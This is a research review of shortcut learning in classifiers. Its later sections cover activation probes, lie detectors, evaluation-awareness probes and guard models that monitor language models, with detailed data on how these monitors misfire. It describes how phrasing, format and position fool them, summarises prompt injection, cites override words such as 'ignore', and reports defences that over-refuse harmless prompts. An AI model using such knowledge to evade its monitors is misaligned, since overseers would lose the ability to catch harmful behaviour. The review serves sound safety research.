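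The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two data sets of simple shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. Heatmaps from integrated gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on dSprites and between 0.99 and 1.00 on 3dshapes. Influential examples scored between 0.68 and 0.89 across both data sets, and a method that extracts concepts scored between 0.57 and 0.74.

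On 3dshapes, the classifier identified the shortcut models at least 98% of the time even when the images did not contain the cue or belong to its class. A person would see no sign of a shortcut in the heatmaps of these images. Learning a shortcut had apparently changed how the models processed unrelated images.

This result gives only limited support to Cardozo and colleagues' claim that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. The cue was unknown to a person looking at the heatmaps, but the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same planted cue. An auditor who could build such a training set would already know what to look for. To test the unknown-cue case, the researchers needed to train the classifier on some cues and test it on others. The classifier may also have used a shortcut itself, by relying on some incidental difference between the two groups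 of models. The result does show that people can overlook information that a heatmap contains, so their failure in the user study does not prove that the information was missing.

### Finding shortcuts in sound

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, came closer to a real unknown-cue test. Their method never receives a list of suspected cues. It works as follows:

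1. Mask parts of a recording and measure how the classifier's output changes, to find the moments that matter most.
2. Keep the most important 10% of the recording and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. Have a language model summarise the descriptions of 30 recordings per class as five recurring concepts.
5. Keep a concept only if it emerges from the descriptions of at least three of the six models.

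The researchers planted cues by selecting recordings instead of editing them. For one classifier, all the training examples of applause also contained laughter. They tested each classifier on recordings with and without the second sound to find out whether it had learned the cue. The score in the table is the average of the classifier's accuracy on the target class and its accuracy on all other recordings.

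| Target and planted cue | Score with cue | Score without cue | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |

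The classifiers learned four of the five cues, and the method clearly identified three of them. For wind, it produced only "continuous sound". Bolaños and colleagues point out that an auditor could work out what this meant by listening to the recordings, but would first have to find the phrase suspicious.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms for models without shortcuts. However, a model trained on clean data passed their test if the concepts included its target class, even if other concepts appeared too. The clean applause model also produced "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". The researchers considered "explosion" a poor description of applause and said "beep" probably came from music that the method had cut into short pieces. Crowd sounds were common in the applause recordings, so "crowd noise" may point to a shortcut that nobody planted, but they did not test whether the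 model used it. An auditor who did not know which cue was planted would have had to investigate all three concepts.

This is still the most encouraging result for cases where the cue is unknown, though it is based on only five cues. The method also needs recordings that contain the cue (laughter, for example).

### Planted words in text

Text classifiers allow similar experiments, and the results depend heavily on technical choices. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted special words in movie reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Depending on the experiment, one word, two words together, or the order of two words determined the label. On test texts where only the planted rule predicted the label, the models followed it almost perfectly, while models trained on the original data did no better than chance.

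The researchers then checked whether the planted words ranked at the top of each attribution. The plain gradient gives each word many values, which must be combined into one score. When the researchers combined them by overall size, the gradient put at least 99% of the planted words at the top in seven of nine experiments with BERT, a widely used language model, but only about half in most experiments with an older type of network. When they averaged the values instead, the share for BERT fell to between 34% and 46%.

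Integrated gradients did worse than the best version of the gradient method on BERT, and its results depended on the baseline. Padding symbols did worse than mask symbols in eight of nine experiments. The studies of MalConv also used padding as the baseline. Their networks are very different from BERT, so they may not share this weakness, but no experiment with a planted shortcut has ruled it out.

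Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested how common a shortcut has to be in the training data to mislead a model. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify movie reviews and linked one actor's name to positive reviews and another's to negative ones. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every test review in which the name contradicted the label. At 0.3%, its accuracy on such reviews was 33 percentage points lower than with the original names.

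They traced the effect to a few components in the later layers that respond to the name and push the output towards a label. An attribution method based on these components separated planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did. Turning the components off reduced the accuracy loss from 30 points to 6. But the researchers knew which words to compare, so this was a known-cue test, as were the experiments by Bastings and colleagues.

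### Searching for cues that nobody has named

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the search for possible shortcuts. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains it. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in both of two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls far enough, the classifier was using the pattern.

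On a task where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, the search found ten patterns. BERT used nine of them and a related model, RoBERTa, used six. Neither model used a pattern in which one sentence contained "always" or "every" and the other "never" or "no", although it had one of the strongest links to a label. For sentiment classifiers, the search found 13 testable patterns, and the rewriting test showed that the model used none of them as shortcuts.

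Ravuru and Srivastava checked their method mainly against biases that earlier researchers had documented. The language model may have encountered these biases in its training data, so the test was not entirely blind. In a data set of toxic comments labeled for eight demographic groups, the method found patterns for six groups but missed "male" and "female".

It also cannot find a shortcut that no simple rule can express, such as a writing style. In one of six datasets for training models on human preferences, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava say they cannot tell whether this dataset has no surface cues or has cues that their rules cannot capture, and an auditor whose search finds nothing cannot tell either.

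### How security researchers judge explanations

Security researchers have mostly evaluated explanation methods without planting shortcuts. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six methods on two Android malware detectors, one malicious-PDF detector and one system that finds vulnerabilities in source code. One of the Android detectors is similar to a raw-byte classifier because it reads an app's unprocessed bytecode (its compiled instructions).

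The main test removed the features that an explanation ranked highest and measured how far the model's score fell. Other tests checked whether explanations were short enough for an analyst to read, stayed the same between runs, worked for every input and were quick to compute. Integrated gradients and a related method did best overall. Three methods that depend on random changes to the input were unstable. For the bytecode detector, two runs on the same app shared at most 4% of their top 50 features on average.

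*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) uses similar criteria, scoring explanations on fidelity, sparsity, stability and latency. These properties are useful, but an explanation can have all of them and still leave the analyst unaware of a shortcut. It might accurately identify the bytes a model used without giving the analyst any reason to suspect them.

Warnecke and colleagues found suspicious features by reading explanations. The PDF detector used the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document, and one Android detector treated the touchscreen feature, together with two other common properties, as a sign of a benign app. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (2022) reports that explanations also exposed spurious features in CTU-13, a network-traffic data set, and that several published systems had used those features. Nobody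 had planted these cues, but they were easier to find because engineered features have names, and an analyst can see at once that paper size has nothing to do with whether a document is malicious.

The bytecode detector had no such names. In malicious apps from three families, Warnecke and colleagues found that the highlighted instructions belonged to harmful functions, such as one that intercepts text messages. The paper's introduction says that all four systems relied on features unrelated to security, but its discussion of this detector does not name any. Without a planted cue, we cannot tell whether the detector had fewer shortcuts or they were harder to recognise in raw instructions.

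### Why the malware cases were easier

Researchers who studied MalConv and the FireEye network were mostly looking for a known cue, because they had already learned from the file format's documentation which bytes to suspect. The cue was also present in every file they inspected, since every Windows program has a DOS header.

Other shortcuts in malware data are more diffuse, like the blur. A compiler can leave patterns across thousands of ordinary instructions, none of which looks out of place. The Rich header is the best example of a shortcut found unexpectedly, but it is a single block in a definite place in the file.

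The planted experiments also cast some doubt on the known-cue findings, because heatmaps often highlighted a tag that a normal model did not use. The malware studies had no comparison detector known to ignore the DOS header, so some of the attribution to it could be a false alarm. The alteration test by Demetrio and colleagues avoids this problem because they observed the label change.

### From images and sound to other inputs

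Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and say that their findings may not apply to other types of data. Scores do not transfer even between similar datasets or between models for the same type of data. Heatmaps revealed the same planted square with 80% accuracy in one set of simple shapes and 100% in another, and the gradient variant that worked best on BERT failed on an older text network. The similarity of 0.67 on hand X-rays is therefore no basis for predicting how well integrated gradients would work on program files.

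Some limits apply to any input because they follow from how the methods work. For example, a heatmap of a program file cannot highlight a cue that the file lacks, and concept activation methods test only the concepts that someone supplies.

The human part of the task differs most, because people can recognise a tag at a glance and laughter within a second, but they cannot read bytes or activations this way. A parser can name the fields of a program file, and sparse autoencoders are an attempt to name activations similarly, but neither guarantees a recognisable name for every cue.

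Planted cues are also simpler than many real ones. The hospital tag pointed to a single class, whereas a trace of a build tool may occur in both malware and goodware, but more often in one. Such weak cues can still matter. Eshuijs and colleagues planted names in 0.1% of reviews, and 20% of those reviews had the opposite label, yet accuracy still fell by 4 points on reviews where the name contradicted the label. An inspection method that finds a cue present in every example of a class may miss one this weak.

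## Controlled tests of learned AI monitors

Activation probes trained to detect harm or deception can instead rely heavily on a text's phrasing, format or position. Researchers have shown this by changing one property of a text at a time. In several of these studies, better training data removed most of the errors, so the problem seems to lie more in how developers collect examples than in the probes themselves. The improved probes still made errors on some cues that their training data had not covered.

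### Harmful prompts from unfamiliar data sets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They used seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a simple type of classifier, trained on the last layer's activations at the last token of each prompt. The harmful and harmless prompts always came from different data sets.

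The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same data sets. The researchers then trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and harmful prompts from one of two other collections. They tested these probes on unfamiliar data sets. The probes detected 0% to 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench, depending on the model and the training data. The probes labelled 79% to 95% of unfamiliar harmless prompts correctly, so they were mostly labelling anything unfamiliar as harmless.

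Sentence form is one possible shortcut. Alpaca is mostly commands, while the two harmful training sets are largely questions. A probe that distinguished questions from commands would do well in training but miss the harmful requests in AdvBench, which are commands. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They reported accuracy but not AUC, so some probes may have ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones but used a threshold that did not suit the new data.

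A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, with 84% to 100% accuracy and mostly above 95%. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes may also rely on surface patterns. This is weak evidence by itself, because it shows that word counts are enough to separate these data sets, but a probe could reach the same accuracy in another way.

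### Harmless content in the phrasing of a harmful request

The key experiment kept the phrasing of harmful prompts and changed their content. A language model, GPT-4o, replaced the harmful words with harmless ones and left the length and sentence structure alone, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for the new prompts is therefore "harmless". The probes gave this label to only 8% to 37% of them and wrongly flagged the rest. (One caption in the paper speaks of high accuracy on these prompts, but the figures show the opposite.)

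GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless prompts, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that the probes wrongly flagged.

| Language model | Source of the original prompts | Content swapped | Content swapped, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
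| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The prompts were harmless before and after the paraphrase, so the change in phrasing must have changed the labels. This is strong evidence that the probes relied on phrasing. But Wang and colleagues did not also paraphrase the harmful originals, so the test does not show that the probes recognise harmless content once the misleading phrasing is gone. The probes had labelled most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, and they might have done the same with paraphrased harmful prompts.

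The researchers also got similar results with activations from the first and middle layers, and with two other classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They concluded that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. But all of these classifiers were simple, and most of the experiments used only the last token. More importantly, none of the probes was trained on harmful and harmless prompts that shared the same phrasing, so the experiments don't show whether the weakness lies in probing itself or in the training data.

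Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models were right at least 96.5% of the time on two harmless and two harmful data sets. The researchers concluded that the models can recognise harm but that the probes fail to use this ability. However, they did not ask the models about the prompts with swapped content, on which the probes had performed badly.

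### Alarming words

Probes can also react to single words. The XSTest test set includes 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes for five language models on AdvBench and Alpaca and found a rate of only 0% to 1.2% on the same prompts. The two studies used different layers, tokens and classifiers, and Wang and colleagues do not report which training data they used for this test. Sentence form may also matter, because XSTest consists mostly of questions, and a probe that had learned to associate harm with AdvBench's commands would rarely flag them.

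Another of Schwarz's results supports this suspicion. Of two simpler classifiers trained on the same data, one that counted only words wrongly flagged 4.8% of the XSTest prompts, and one that counted only strings of letters wrongly flagged 0.8%. Such classifiers can barely tell one sense of "kill" from another, so a low rate on XSTest is poor evidence that a monitor takes context into account.

*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports evidence that its probes do not depend strongly on single words. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the probes' AUC by only 0.7 percentage points, and the probes beat a word-count classifier by at least 10 points in most comparisons. But a synonym leaves the rest of the sentence intact, so this test could not detect the reliance on phrasing that the swapped prompts revealed. Suitable substitutions were also possible in only 820 of 4,000 prompts. Prompt length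 remained a possible shortcut, since a classifier given only prompt length reached an AUC of 0.995 in one comparison.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A better test pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that differ in little else. Schwarz had language models write such pairs, reviewed them by hand and kept 450. A pair might contrast adapting a malicious program for unauthorised use with analysing it during an authorised investigation. The main test used 70 of the pairs.

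The probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had an AUC of at least 0.996 on their original task, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs. They gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of pairs, so they had learned something relevant. But a harmless request in one pair often scored higher than a harmful request in another. With thresholds set on the original data, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Three other types of classifier, trained on the same activations, flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

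The word-count classifiers did much worse, with AUCs of 0.535 to 0.567. The probes had therefore picked up information that word counts did not capture. Because both methods scored above 0.97 on the original task, those scores were little help in determining what the probes had learned.

Schwarz then trained simple classifiers on the pairs, using activations from three of the language models. The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs left out of training and 0.930 to 0.982 on two further collections of pairs. The activations therefore contained the distinction, and simple classifiers could use it once the training data required it, which makes it unlikely that the problem is inherent to probing.

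Part of the improvement may come from new shortcuts, though. Text-only classifiers trained on pairs in the same way had an AUC of 0.865 to 0.955. Some difference in wording is unavoidable, because the text has to express whether the request is harmful. But language models wrote all the pairs and may also have phrased harmful and harmless requests differently in ways unrelated to harm.

### Changing only the training data

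Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, separated the effect of the data from the effect of the classifier. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert the agent from its user's request. Developers usually train probes to detect injections on recordings of attacked sessions, with the moments just after the agent has read the injected text as positive examples and other moments in the same sessions as negative examples.

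These moments differ in more than the injection. Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that uses only seven numbers, which describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. It reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test.

They then added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also added the attackers' requests as plain text, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. The table gives medians over six language models, for applications included in the probes' training data.

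| Probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Other harmless instructions flagged | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 80% | 98% | 90% | 79% |
| New classifier, standard data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 91% |
| New classifier, added examples | 17% | 11% | 33% | 95% |

The last two rows use the same type of classifier, so the difference between them comes from the data. False alarms are measured at a threshold of 0.5. The last column uses a stricter threshold that flags 1% of normal material. At that threshold, most of the improvement in attacks caught came from the new classifier.

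The added examples removed the shortcuts they were designed for, but only partly removed a related one. All the look-alikes in training used one attack format. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other formats, the improved probe flagged 49% of them, compared with 92% for the same classifier trained on standard data. Similarly, training the malware classifiers on packed goodware did not prevent false alarms on files from an unfamiliar packer.

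The improved probe flagged only 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes in applications new to the probes, but it also missed more attacks. At the 0.5 threshold, it caught 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe. With a threshold set on normal material from the new application, the improved probe caught 74% of successful attacks and the standard probe caught 87%. The extra examples also cut a text-only filter's false-alarm rate on look-alikes in familiar applications from 81% to 4%, so the shortcut came from the data and was not specific to activations.

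### Recognising a test by its format

Some probes are supposed to detect evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability could behave better in tests than elsewhere. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, such as four answer options.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's format from whether it is a test. Devbunova had a language model rewrite user requests in benchmark format, used the opening lines of a dialogue data set as test questions in a conversational format, and matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the ordinary requests. The table gives the share of each group that a probe for Llama 3.1 8B labelled as a test.

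| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test questions | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe's output tracked the benchmark format in almost every case. A formal tone without that format had practically no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

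The second probe may have found another shortcut, although Devbunova concludes that it learned the underlying concept. Every user request, rewritten or not, came from one collection of conversations, while all the test questions came from other data sets, so a probe that recognised the topics typical of that collection would also do well. The second probe labelled none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although both are test sets. These prompts may resemble real misuse too closely to show whether the probe learned the concept, but the result does not suggest that it recognises tests in general.

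The language model itself may also use format as its cue. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters cited formatting or artificial-looking details in more than 90% of cases, and the largest models, with 12 to 14 billion, did so in about 60%. If these explanations are accurate, a probe that responds to format may correctly reflect how a small model classifies a prompt, even when the model's classification is wrong.

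### Deception and role-play

In many training sets for deception probes, the dishonest answers follow a different instruction from the honest ones. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the instruction stays the same. They used system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) to give three language models one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected false answers given in character. They collected true answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants.

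In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the persona prompt. In the second, the researchers placed the true and false answers both after the persona prompt. They also built a test in which the wrong answer obeyed an instruction and the right one broke it. For example, when the instruction asked for square brackets, the wrong sum appeared in square brackets and the right sum in round ones. The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

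| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Right answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Honest and deceptive characters in stories | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

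The last column suggests that most of the earlier probes had partly learned to detect disobedience. The new probe's training data included questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer, so answering truthfully meant disobeying the prompt. This makes its perfect score on the bracket test unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with persona prompts is more informative because the training data contained no such personas.

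von Klinski and colleagues also tested two other possible shortcuts: how likely an answer is in its context, and whether it agrees with the persona's beliefs. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" did almost perfectly on these tests and on the one with brackets, but its AUC with persona prompts was only 0.171. The researchers infer that it probably relied on some other cue that they had not identified. Passing a test for every known shortcut was therefore no guarantee that the probe would work.

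Whether a probe has made an error also depends on how a study defines a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement in character as a lie, because it can mislead a user whatever the reason for it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count a false statement as honest when it follows from a persona's limited knowledge, such as that of a medieval peasant. Flagging such a statement would be correct under the first definition but a false positive under the second. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues tested two earlier deception probes on such personas, on obvious sarcasm and on actors' lines, and often found high false-positive rates.

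*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares probes trained with different instructions and different facts. The choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the training data only 2.5%. The paper suggests that the probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the subject. But they may instead respond to the wording of the instruction, which would fit the result equally well because their performance would also depend mainly on the system prompt.

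### How many examples a probe needs

If training data is the main problem, developers need to know how much to collect and what kind. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. The probes had to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that follow the user's instruction.

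Many of the 14 test sets controlled for topic. In all six instruction-following sets and three of the four harmful-reply sets, each pair of examples shared the user's message and differed in the reply, so a probe that detected only the topic would do no better than chance.

Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with the formula

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}$$

where $A(n)$ is the AUC after $n$ training examples, $L$ and $U$ are its lower and upper limits, and $k$ sets the steepness. At $n = m$, the curve is halfway between the limits, so $m$ is the number of examples that brings half the possible gain. The table gives medians for Gemma 3 27B. Transfer is the AUC of a probe trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the other kinds.

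| Concept | Examples for half the gain, mixed kinds | Examples for half the gain, one kind | Transfer, synthetic data | Transfer, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 22 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 22 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 164 | 11 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Each kind of conversation needed only a few examples. Instruction-following needed far more in total because examples of one failure, such as an unjustified refusal, taught a probe little about another, such as contradicting a document. Checkervarty proposes a rule for estimating how many times more examples a mixed set needs than a set of one kind:

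$$R = 1 + 2(K - 1)(1 - T)$$

$K$ is the number of kinds and $T$ is the transfer AUC. $R$ is 1 when transfer is perfect and $K$ when transfer is no better than chance. For the real instruction data, the rule gives $1 + 2 \times 5 \times 0.41 = 5.1$, close to the measured 4.7. For the synthetic data, it gives 3, but the measured value is about 5.

These results are more encouraging than those of Wang and colleagues. The largest training sets gave an average AUC of 0.87 to 0.89 for harmful replies, even when the language models that wrote the training data were given only the concept and nothing about the test sets. The probes combined information from all tokens instead of using only the last one. But AUC does not depend on a threshold, and judging a reply is a different task from judging a request. One of the test sets paired harmful content with standard refusals, so a probe could do well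 on it by recognising refusals. Checkervarty also used a small set of examples from the same sources as the test sets to decide when to stop training, so these sources were not completely held out.

Real examples of serious misbehaviour may be very rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with only 1 to 10 positive examples. Compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples, adding many negatives raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam (1,750 negatives) and 0.055 for honesty (340 negatives). With 50 to 150 positive examples, the benefit almost disappeared.

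This does not show that the probes learned the right feature, because the main tests used the same data sets as the training. On text-message spam, which was new to the probes, the extra negatives made little difference to AUC and slightly reduced the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam from the few real examples. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but a 10- or 20-fold increase made the probes worse. They suspect that the probes began to learn the language model's style, which would be a shortcut introduced by the added data.

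### Defences and guard models that read text

Shortcuts also affect language models that developers fine-tune on labelled attacks. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the questions in first place and 90% of those in second place, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the original model. Attacks in the training data often come late in a prompt, so the model had apparently learned to reject whatever comes second. Inserting a single word that is common in attacks also raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%, while comparable technical terms did not have this effect.

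*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports similar results for 61 harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" and "override". Models with the StruQ defence refused about 70% of them, including an explanation of how to ignore spaces when comparing files. Models with another defence, SecAlign, refused 3% to 7% of the ordinary texts but 45% to 65% of those about security. SecAlign had apparently replaced a simple keyword rule with a narrower one.

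Guard models are separate language models that check prompts or replies for harmful content. Several current ones react much less to such words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested them on harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of prompt injections. As the number of words increased from one to three, false alarms rose from 1.8% to 10.6% for Granite, from 0% to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and from 0% to 2.7% for Llama Guard 4. The last figure represents only three prompts. Guard models look mainly for harmful content, so words such as "ignore" may never have been useful cues in their training. The models could still over-react to other words. *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, describes a guard model that sometimes flagged the mere mention of a sensitive subject, though the benchmark had arguably mislabelled some of the prompts behind these apparent false alarms as safe.

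A low false-alarm rate is more convincing when the test also contains harmful prompts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes Arbiter, a guard model that reasons about a prompt before labelling it. Arbiter wrongly flagged only 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and its F1 score of 95.6% on the whole test shows that it did not do this by flagging very little.

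Other developers have changed the training data, as Kale and Vishwanath did for probes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained with 155,769 harmless prompts that each match a harmful one in topic and, where possible, in vocabulary, which makes a simple keyword rule much less useful in training. The training data also include 9,928 harmless prompts listed under the name XSTest, so a good score on that test would be weaker evidence for this model than for one not trained on such prompts.

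## Inspecting the features a monitor has learned

Controlled tests of a monitor usually begin with a suspicion, such as that it reacts to phrasing or to an alarming word. Inspecting what the monitor has learned might reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected. Because activations have no documented format, researchers rely on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which convert activations into features with short descriptions, and more recently on language models trained to describe activations in English. Both methods have helped researchers find real shortcuts, but features with sensible descriptions can still fail on new data, and the descriptions are often wrong.

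### A full stop at the end of the text

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a close parallel to the padding artefacts in malware detectors. They trained probes for 113 classification tasks, mainly on activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B. On the task of telling ChatGPT's writing from people's, a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature reached an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation.

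The researchers then found that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The probes read only the activations at the last token, so they were especially likely to pick up this difference. It had nothing to do with who wrote the text and probably came from data collection or cleaning.

They could have found this without an SAE. When they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, punctuation got the highest scores. An auditor can run the same test on any probe. The test mainly shows the strongest pattern, while an SAE can split a probe into several features. Neither method measured how much of the full probe's accuracy came from the endings.

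Inspection also exposed wrong labels in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One SAE feature often conflicted with the official label, and many of the sentences labelled grammatical did look ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the official label for 25% of them. An ordinary probe pointed to the same errors.

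### Descriptions that mislead

The full stop was easy to recognise as a shortcut, but an auditor usually has to rely on a feature's description, which is often a guess generated by a language model. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, researchers then score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text. A description can score well on this test even if it describes something that merely tends to occur with what the feature detects.

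Kantamneni and colleagues found feature descriptions that could lead an auditor to reject a useful feature or trust a flawed one. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors, so an auditor would probably have rejected it as a shortcut. Another feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English text, and its description, "mentions of living rooms", seemed to match the task. The AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase, a limit that the description did not suggest.

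### Leaving out one data set at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, looked for unreliable features in probes that detect malicious prompts. Fomin works at Zenity, a security company with a commercial interest in this subject. The study combined 18 public data sets totaling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included harmful requests, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, ordinary instructions and business emails.

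For the main tests, Fomin merged two similar data sets, leaving 17 data sets in total. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. In those 11, anything that identifies the data set also predicts the label, much as traces of Microsoft's tools predicted goodware in early malware collections.

In ordinary cross-validation, each data set contributes to both training and testing. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which holds out each data set in turn, trains a probe on all the others, and tests it on the one held out. The table gives the AUC for probes on four language models.

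| Language model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four probes looked almost identical and nearly perfect in cross-validation. The averages also hide large differences between data sets. The Llama probe's accuracy on one collection of injections fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when that collection was left out of training, but on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

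Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. Nearly all the password attacks came from one data set, and so did all the attacks in tool output. Leaving out such a data set removes all or nearly all examples of one type of attack from training, and even a probe that didn't rely on shortcuts could miss an attack unlike any it had seen.

### The retention score

To find out which features depended on particular data sets, Fomin trained probes on SAE features and compared their coefficients. If $w_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ in the probe trained on all the data, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its coefficient when data set $i$ is left out, the feature's retention is

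$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature responds to email headers and has a coefficient of −2.0, so it counts as evidence that a prompt is harmless. The coefficient is −1.9 when the monitor is trained without a collection of jokes, −1.8 without a collection of questions, and −0.4 without a collection of harmless business emails. The ratios to the original coefficient are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, and the retention is the smallest of these, 0.2. Most of the feature's weight depended on the business emails.

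Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 met this criterion for Llama (28%) and 22 for Gemma (44%). The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut, because a probe can shift weight between two sound features that carry similar information when the data change.

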